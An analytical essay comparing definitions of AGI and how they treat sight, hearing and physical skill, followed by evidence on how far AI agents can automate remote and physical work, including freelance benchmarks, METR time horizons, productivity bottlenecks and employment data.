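A machine without a body could therefore score 100 per cent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but only 50 per cent under this formula. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose such choices of weights and tests, even though psychologists didn't develop the underlying theory to decide whether a machine is an AGI.

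How one combines the scores matters as much as the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a simple total can hide a crippling weakness, such as GPT-5's zero for storing memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with a range of generalised means, which have the form

M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to x₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities as fractions of full marks. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent. Lower values of p give weak abilities more influence, so at p = 0.5 GPT-5 gets 49 per cent. As p approaches 0, the result falls to zero if any score is zero. GPT-5's average over the range of p is about 24 per cent.

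In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed the original scores of 27 and 57 per cent, although several stronger models had come out since GPT-5.

### Definitions that use work or a set of tests

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't mention senses or bodies, so they matter only as far as valuable work requires them. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can postpone something it still considers part of its goal.

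Because the definition requires a machine to outperform people at "most" work, whether a machine without a body can meet it depends heavily on how much work is physical. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that people could do 60 per cent of all work, measured by value, entirely through a computer. A machine without a body would then have to outperform people at more than five sixths of that work. If the share were 45 per cent, no such machine could qualify, however intelligent it was.

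Morris and colleagues see measurability as an advantage of an economic definition of AGI, but object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may not have a clear price. They also prefer to judge a system by what it could do, because laws or customs can prevent people from using a capable machine. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a product such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being intelligent.

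Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, defines AGI by a set of tests, which are listed in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A single software system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which players can exchange text, images and audio, and judges try hard to expose the machine. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it must also assemble a detailed one-eighth scale model of a Ferrari racing car. The remaining tests require high scores on sets of written problems. The system needs to pass the Turing test and assemble the car only once each, so the question seems designed to give forecasters a clear result.

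In October 2025, the forecasters' central estimate was October 2033. By March 2026, it was September 2032. We can't tell from these dates how much of the wait is due to the car requirement, because the system has to meet every criterion.

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* argues that people demand more of machines after each advance, and says that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. But physical requirements are not simply an example of this habit, since some were proposed years before that result. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed in 2010 that a machine should make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Metaculus question dates from August 2020.

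Andrew Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which keeps Turing's judge but replaces conversation with a job. The test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom, but no webcam. The judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal the plan in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call centre operator and then take calls, with feedback throughout. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person. It may have to read a screen, listen to callers and speak, but it needs no physical skill beyond operating the computer.

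Ng gives two reasons for the change. The first is that useful work is a better goal for AI than deception, and he recalls that imitating typing errors helped programs to fool judges in the Loebner Prize. The second is that a secret plan prevents developers from tuning a model to known questions. But one pass covers only one job, and a program built for call centres might pass because the judge happened to set call-centre work. To show general intelligence, the machine would have to succeed with many judges who set very different work.

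### A proposal to give up the single scale

All these definitions measure a machine against people to judge whether it has reached some point. In *The next Turing tests* (*Science*, August 2026), Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues want to stop ranking machines this way and ask three other questions, which the Cambridge research centre CHIA summarises in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). "Diversity" is whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. "Partnership" is whether working with it helps people think or makes them dependent and less skilled. "Systemicity" is how it affects society more widely.

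Under this approach, poor eyesight is a serious fault in a machine that inspects bridges but irrelevant in one that edits contracts. The last two questions are about the effects of using a machine, which can't be worked out from a list of abilities. But the proposal can't settle whether AGI has arrived, and a contract or law that depends on AGI would still need a threshold.

| Definition | Criterion | Sight and sound | Physical action | Main reason |
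|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | At least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks (Competent AGI) | Included, no fixed share | Makes a system more general, but not required | AGI concerns cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | At least 28 points | Excluded | Measures the mind, not its hardware |
| OpenAI | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | As the work requires | As the work requires | None given in the charter |
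| Metaculus | Passes a two-hour Turing test and other tests | Images and audio in conversation | Assembles a model car | Apparently, clear results |
| Ng | Does a multi-day job as well as a skilled person | Whatever reaches the player through a computer | Excluded | Tests useful work, not deception |
| Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues | No single threshold | As the role requires | As the role requires | Different systems suit different roles |

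### Three cases

The table covers three cases that each lack sight, hearing or physical skill: a text-only model that has passed a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, a multimodal model without a body, and a well-educated person who is blind and paralysed but can hear and speak. It shows whether each could count as generally intelligent if they did as well as possible at everything else.

| Definition | Text-only model | Multimodal model | Blind and paralysed person |
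|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, about 72% | Yes, 100% | No, about 84% |
| OpenAI | Depends on the work | Depends on the work | No |
| Metaculus | No | Only if it can control a robot | No |
| Ng | In jobs that need only text | Yes | In many jobs |
| Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

Passing a Turing test in text is not enough for AGI under any of these definitions. Metaculus includes a Turing test as one of several requirements, and a model that couldn't open a photograph would fail that test too. The text-only model loses 28 points under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, however well it converses. It might handle the calls in Ng's test if it could use separate software to turn speech into text and back. Whether it passes could then depend on whether that software counts as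 part of the machine. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools.

The multimodal model does much better, because most of these definitions demand nothing that requires a body. The exception is Metaculus, which requires the model to be able to control a suitable robot that someone provides.

### A person who can't see or move

Suppose the person in the last column is a lawyer who lost her sight and the use of her limbs in an accident. She can still argue a case, learn a language and notice when a witness contradicts himself. Few people would say the accident took away her general intelligence. A criterion for general intelligence that she fails must be measuring something else, such as how closely she resembles a typical person or how many kinds of job she could do.

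On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, she would lose 10 points for vision, 4 for visual working memory, perhaps 2 for combining the senses, and a few more for minor items such as sketching and moving a mouse quickly. Under the generalised mean with p close to 0, her zero for vision would reduce her whole score to nearly nothing. Even more strangely, the formula that gives physical skill half the weight could score her below a robot with perfect physical skill and no other ability. Visual reasoning is one of the formula's four cognitive domains, so if she scored zero on that and on sensorimotor skill but had full marks elsewhere, her generality would be 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5 per cent, while the robot's would be 50 per cent.

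Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they are defining AGI for machines, not grading people. They also say that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, so a sighted person who can't keep a beat would fall short too. This is a fair defence of the test as a high standard, but it means that a machine scoring below 100 per cent may still have general intelligence, just as a helicopter that fails the seagull test can still fly.

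Morris and colleagues handle the blind lawyer's case better, because they ask for most tasks rather than all. They point out that people also perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent. But if the list of tasks included many specialised skills, few people, with or without disabilities, would match the median skilled adult on most of it. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but they also hold that one which lags behind people in any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. They don't say how they would combine the lawyer's hearing with her lack of sight, so it is unclear whether she would lag in perception.

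Testers could avoid much of this problem by examining each mental ability through whatever channel a person or machine has. An examiner could describe a folded shape to the lawyer and ask what it would look like unfolded. Giving GPT-5 good descriptions of the puzzles would likewise show whether its zero for visual reasoning came from poor sight or poor reasoning.

The lawyer's case shows that general intelligence doesn't require sight or movement. Some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories but still reason well, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories might not be decisive on its own. But such a person still has nearly all the other abilities. A machine that couldn't see, move, remember yesterday or tell when it was guessing would lack far more than any of these people, so their cases don't show that it could be generally intelligent.

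### When physical skill belongs in the definition

People also use definitions of AGI to predict economic effects, and they may be right to include physical skill for that purpose. The lawyer's inability to repair a roof has no bearing on her intelligence, but a machine with exactly her abilities wouldn't put roofers out of work. OpenAI's definition is suited to predicting economic effects. The lawyer fails it, but that isn't an objection to the definition, because no individual outperforms humanity at most kinds of work.

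Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "AGI" for cognitive ability and use "Replacement AI" for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Using one term for both could lead someone to conclude that a machine isn't intelligent because it can't fold clothes, or that a machine will replace builders because it is intelligent.

Including physical skill in a definition of AGI can also delay warnings about dangerous AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could automate much of the economy before it masters simple physical tasks, and that it could threaten national security while falling short of some definitions of AGI because it can't drive a car. They prefer to track specific abilities, such as carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks or doing AI research without people.

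Even in a definition meant for economic forecasting, requiring one physical task adds little. A robot that assembles a model car from instructions might still be unable to lift a patient or work in the rain. To predict effects on employment, a definition would have to cover a range of physical tasks and weight each by its share of people's work.

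## What passing the test implies for automating work

GPT-5 passed the Turing test in fifteen-minute games, but when researchers gave it real freelance projects in 2025, it completed only 1.7 per cent of them to a standard a client would accept. A pass in a short game is therefore poor evidence that a machine can do people's work. Someone who believes general intelligence is enough for most jobs could reply that GPT-5 didn't have it. The result would then count against link 3, from a pass to general intelligence, rather than link 4.

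### Why conversation is easier than work

In the Turing test, a mistake about filling in a tax return can make a machine seem more human, but an accountant has to fill in the return correctly. Work also takes longer than the test, since the median fifteen-minute game had 22 messages, while the median project in that freelance set took a professional 11.5 hours. A player can recover from an odd remark when the judge changes the subject, but a wrong measurement at the start of an architect's project spoils every drawing that depends on it. Most work also involves using tools, for example to open a client's files, run a program and fix whatever went wrong. Ng's proposed test, which replaces the conversation with several days on the job, would cover much of this.

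On the other hand, a machine doesn't have to seem human to do a job. If it read 400 invoices in a minute, a judge would know it was a machine, but a client would welcome the speed.

### Text, images and sound, and physical work

Jobs differ in how much they require beyond text.

| Type of job | Examples | What a machine needs besides language |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Translating contracts, answering customers' emails | Tools such as a browser or a database |
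| Remote work with images or sound | Editing video, drawing floor plans, selling by telephone | Sight or hearing good enough to check its own work |
| Physical work | Nursing, plumbing, cooking | A body, or a person to act for it |

Many jobs combine work in text with visual or physical work. A programmer works mostly in text but has to look at the screen to see whether a button is in the right place, and a plumber also writes invoices.

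In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used survey data on what each occupation involves to estimate that people could do 37 per cent of jobs in the United States entirely from home. These jobs pay more than average and account for 46 per cent of wages. Poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs. According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman see 37 per cent as an upper bound. For example, their classification includes most teaching jobs, although teachers can't break up fights between pupils remotely.

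In Gallup's later surveys, about half of full-time employees in the United States said they could do their job from home at least some of the time. That figure is higher partly because it includes jobs that still require some days on site, so it doesn't show that remote work has grown.

Neither estimate separates text-only jobs from those that need images or sound. But if wages are a fair measure of value, Dingel and Neiman's figure suggests that a machine without a body could not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

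### Freelance projects as a test of remote work

The best direct evidence about remote work comes from Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects, most bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each has a written brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The brief and files go to an AI agent, a model that can use a computer and work through many steps by itself. Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

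The scores for November 2026 in this table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Agent | Reported | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Grok 4 | October 2025 | 2.1% |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
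| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and Fable 5.2 more than doubled the previous version's score. Progress this fast makes it risky to claim that there are things agents cannot do. But Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the projects.

At least 13 of the index's 23 categories of work produce visual or audio work, including animation, 3D modelling, architecture, interior design, logos, games and audio production. One client wanted five short animations of a pair of earbuds, made from a few photographs. Another wanted three designs for a bathroom, each shown from several angles, and plans with the dimensions in feet and inches.

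In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in 46 per cent of the agents' work, missing or incomplete parts in 36 per cent, corrupt or unusable files in 18 per cent, and inconsistencies in 15 per cent. Some work had several of these faults. A house looked different from one view to the next, floor plans didn't match the client's sketches, and voice-overs sounded robotic. Mazeika and colleagues say many failures occurred because the agents couldn't check their work and fix mistakes, particularly when checking meant looking at a building from several sides or playing a game.

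Poor sight doesn't explain all the failures. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes, and any computer can read a video's length from the file. The agents also did well on some projects with images and sound, such as making advertisements and logos, creating sound effects for a retro video game, and separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment. A specialised generator or program could do most of each of these projects, and there was less to keep consistent. The agents that failed were from 2025, and the newer model's score of 41.3 per cent doesn't show which kinds of project it can complete.

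The index also leaves out a lot of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team, or waiting weeks to see whether the work succeeded, which probably makes the index easier than remote work as a whole. But they also excluded most writing because AI could already do much of it, which makes the index harder.

An agent that fails most of the time can still be worth trying, because an attempt is cheap. In 2025 the average attempt cost $2.34, and an evaluator took about 11 minutes to assess it. If the evaluator's time costs $50 an hour, each attempt costs about $12. The median project cost $200, so trying an agent first pays off if it succeeds more than about 6 per cent of the time. The client loses about $7 per project at a 2.5 per cent success rate and saves about $70 at 41.3 per cent.

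The real saving would probably be smaller. The best 2025 agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects but earned only 1.2 per cent of the money, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects. Newer models may cost more per attempt, and the evaluators could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version, which a client wouldn't have. Even so, at this success rate clients have a reason to try an agent before hiring a freelancer.

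### How long a task AI can complete

Another measure of AI's ability to work is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, times them, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

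The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, in roughly nine months.

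The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But the people METR timed differ a lot in speed. If they were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

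A horizon of 27 hours also doesn't mean that a model can do half of everything that takes people 27 hours. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer would need to know which group a task belonged to.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons to vary enormously between fields. The tasks are also self-contained, so the human completion times are closer to those of a new recruit than of someone who has worked on the project for years. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of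 work than when it is checked automatically.

Models are still weak at tasks that require judgement. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easy to train because answers are easy to check automatically.

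Results from real workplaces are more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models. These figures suggest a horizon of two or three hours for this work, about a tenth of METR's.

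Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even wider gap when models must succeed 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, the horizons he calculates from benchmark trends are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. He concludes that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work.

Naam is right that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real ones, but the 80 per cent standard exaggerates the gap. Researchers sometimes ask for something impossible or describe it badly. If 15 per cent of requests were like that and an agent failed them all, it would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall, and it might manage that only on very short tasks. A human assistant would also fail many of the impossible or badly described requests. A fair comparison would give people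 and agents the same requests and the same knowledge of the project.

### Why faster work may not mean much more output

Even an agent that does part of a job perfectly may not increase output much, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. Suppose that a worker spends a share s of her time on tasks that AI makes k times faster. Each unit of output used to take 1 unit of time and now takes (1 − s) + s/k, so her output rises by a factor of

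1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI makes 60 per cent of a worker's job ten times faster, each unit of work takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so she produces about 2.2 times as much. If AI did that 60 per cent instantly, she would still produce only 2.5 times as much.

| Share of the job sped up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
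| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Automating the last few per cent of a job matters most when AI is fast. Raising the share of the job AI handles from 90 to 99 per cent barely helps if AI only doubles the worker's speed on that share, but it multiplies her output by ten if AI is instant. Automation could therefore have modest effects for years and then large ones quite suddenly, when AI takes over the tasks that had limited output.

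The formula assumes that AI's work is correct. Suppose instead that the worker has to check all of it, which takes a tenth as long as doing it herself, and redo whatever is wrong. If AI handles 60 per cent of her job and succeeds 41.3 per cent of the time, each unit of output takes 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.587) = 0.81 of the original time, so she produces 1.2 times as much in the same time. With a success rate of 2.5 per cent, she would be slightly slower than without AI.

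Software development seems to have a bottleneck like this. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Under the formula, making coding alone 2.8 times faster would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding was about 36 per cent of the work. The rest could be deciding what to build, reviewing code and fixing problems. But some of the extra activity may have been code of little value, which the formula doesn't account for. Downloads didn't rise to match either, so limited demand for new software may be part of the bottleneck.

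OpenAI expects something similar in its own research. In an earlier post with the same title, from September 2026, it reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not speed up as much. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Bottlenecks also arise between jobs. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Dingel and Neiman warned against treating the share of jobs that people can do at home as a share of output, because those jobs and the others depend on each other. An architect who works ten times faster doesn't produce ten times as many houses unless there are more builders. If we treat the whole economy as one job and use the 46 per cent of wages from remote work as s, output could reach at most about 1.9 times its current level, even if AI did all remote work instantly.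 Reaching that limit would require many remote workers, such as architects, to move into jobs that can't be done remotely, such as building.

### Collecting what workers know

Matt Mahoney argued that text prediction is enough to pass the Turing test, but he doesn't think it is enough to automate work cheaply. In 2013 he estimated that automating human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, as he recalls in *The Future of AI* (Mahoney, 2025). Most of that would go to collecting about a billion bits of knowledge from each person, which can't be done faster than people can speak or type.

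A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute, at about 5 bits per word, conveys 45,000 bits an hour. At that rate, a billion bits would take about 22,000 hours, or eleven years of full-time work. Divided among 8 billion people, $1 quadrillion is $125,000 each, or a little under $6 an hour. That total equals eight or nine years of the world's economic output.

This is probably far more than it would cost to automate most work. People know many of the same things, so nobody needs to dictate them 8 billion times, and much of this knowledge is already in the text that language models learn from. Employers can also collect knowledge as a by-product of work, from emails, recorded calls and corrections to an agent's drafts, for much less than it would cost to pay people to dictate it.

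Mahoney's estimate does reflect a real obstacle, though. Experienced workers know things that no public text contains, such as which supplier always delivers late or why the last attempt to fix a program failed. This is why METR compares its horizons to the work of a new recruit. An agent has to acquire this knowledge, and the workers who have it may not want to help train their replacement.

### AI that directs human hands

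A machine without a body could still affect physical jobs by telling people what to do. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect AI to direct human workers before robots are good enough to replace them. For example, someone with no training might point a phone at a leaking tap while a multimodal model explains which valve to close and which part to buy.

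This would work best where the hard part is knowing what to do. If a plumber spends 30 per cent of her time on diagnosis and planning, doing that part instantly would multiply her output by only 1.4. The larger effect might be that a novice could replace her for repairs that need little manual skill. Instructions help much less with finding a vein with a needle or welding a pipe, which take practice. The model would also have to interpret the scene on camera correctly, and leading models still make many spatial errors.

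AI could affect physical workers' wages for some tasks well before robots can work reliably in unfamiliar homes. An employer might pay less for expert knowledge and more for manual skill.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks imitating people is the wrong goal for AI. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that a machine that closely resembles a worker can replace her, which weakens her bargaining power and shifts income to the machine's owners. A machine that does what people can't makes them more productive and so tends to make their work more valuable. He calls imitation a trap because those who lose their economic power also lose the political power to change the outcome.

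Brynjolfsson also argues that the gains from imitating humans are limited. If inventors in ancient Greece had automated every job of their time, people would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. He thinks companies still favour replacing workers too strongly, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

The distinction is harder to apply to general-purpose models than to machines built for one task. The same agent can help a designer try out twenty ideas or replace her, so the outcome depends on how employers use it and how much more design work clients want. New kinds of work may not protect people from being replaced. Mazeika and colleagues point out that calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI that could do all current remote work could probably learn new remote jobs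 too. People who lost remote work would then be better off looking for manual work, at least until robots improved.

### What the employment figures show

In December 2025, Mahoney wrote that AI had "yet to put a dent in the job market". A year later, the effects were visible in some occupations but small overall. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers normally lay off well over a million people a month. HRD America reported that US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled.

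Goldman also sees AI reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. These are mostly remote jobs, and they include graphic design, so the effect isn't limited to text. AI may so far be having the opposite effect on physical work. Goldman estimates that construction connected with data centres has 319,000 more jobs than it would have if its earlier trend had continued.

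The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors prefer that explanation to falling sales. But the count doesn't include hiring that a company avoids by using AI. It also leaves out freelancers who lose commissions, so it would miss most of the people whose work Mazeika and colleagues used in their index. We can't isolate AI's effect from total unemployment either, because interest rates and trade also affect it. Better evidence would come from comparing similar workers, and the number of new hires, across jobs that AI can do to different degrees.

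The figures also provide little evidence about the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, after Goldman's count ended, and companies usually take months to reorganise work around a new tool.
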